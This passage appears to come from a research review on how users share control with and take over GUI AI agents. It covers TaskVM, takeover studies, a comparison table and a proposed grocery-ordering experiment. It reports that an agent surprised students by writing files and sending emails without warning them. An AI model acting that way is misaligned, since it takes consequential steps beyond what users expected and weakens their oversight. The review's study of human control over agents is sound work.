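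TaskVM is also one of the few examples of task-level shared control, because the user can edit the desired result while the agent does the clicking. If a colleague changes the same document meanwhile, TaskVM marks the conflict and lets the user settle it instead of overwriting the change. Task-level sharing is a better model for GUI agents than the jointly held steering wheel, because the user and the agent don't have to use the same pointer.

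Other studies of GUI agents address related questions. *Sidekick* tested how well people multitask and follow an agent's progress, but not how they take over. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* recorded people taking over a live agent in different styles, but they all used the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues gave people a button to interrupt a simulated agent and didn't compare it with anything else.

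The table shows which findings from other machines have support from AI agents.

| Finding | Evidence from AI agents |
| --- | --- |
| Acting together feels more controllable than taking turns (cars, but not telepresence robots) | None |
| A light touch can trigger an unwanted takeover (cars) | None |
| More assistance weakens the sense of agency (aircraft, swarms of robots) | None from GUI agents, though pointer assistance had a similar effect |
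| People want more control when the risk is higher (household robots) | Some: people in Apple's study wanted the agent to ask before irreversible steps |
| Correct but unexpected actions disturb people (aircraft) | Some: students reported similar surprise |

The last row comes from *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used OpenClaw. The agent surprised them by writing files and sending emails without warning. The paper compares this with earlier research on pilots, who were confused when cockpit automation did the right thing unexpectedly. An agent should therefore tell the user before it sends an email, even if the user would have approved it.

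Two planned experiments will help a little, though neither has results yet and neither involves sharing a pointer or a screen. *Agency Over Time* (Sarraf and Iden, 2026) describes a planned four-week experiment that varies who starts an interaction with an AI writing assistant and how far the user can steer it. *Calibrating Human Control in Agentic AI* (Haq and Chiu, 2026) describes one that will vary an agent's autonomy, how openly it shows uncertainty, and how hard it is to override, in a task of sorting customer-support requests.

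A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. People would order groceries with three versions of the same agent. One would hand over control only when the user pressed a button, one would hand it over at any touch, and one would keep working while the user edited a shared list. The researchers would plant a mistake in some orders and bump the mouse during others. They would compare how quickly people stopped the agent, how often they took over by accident, how many wrong orders went through, and how much effort and control people reported.
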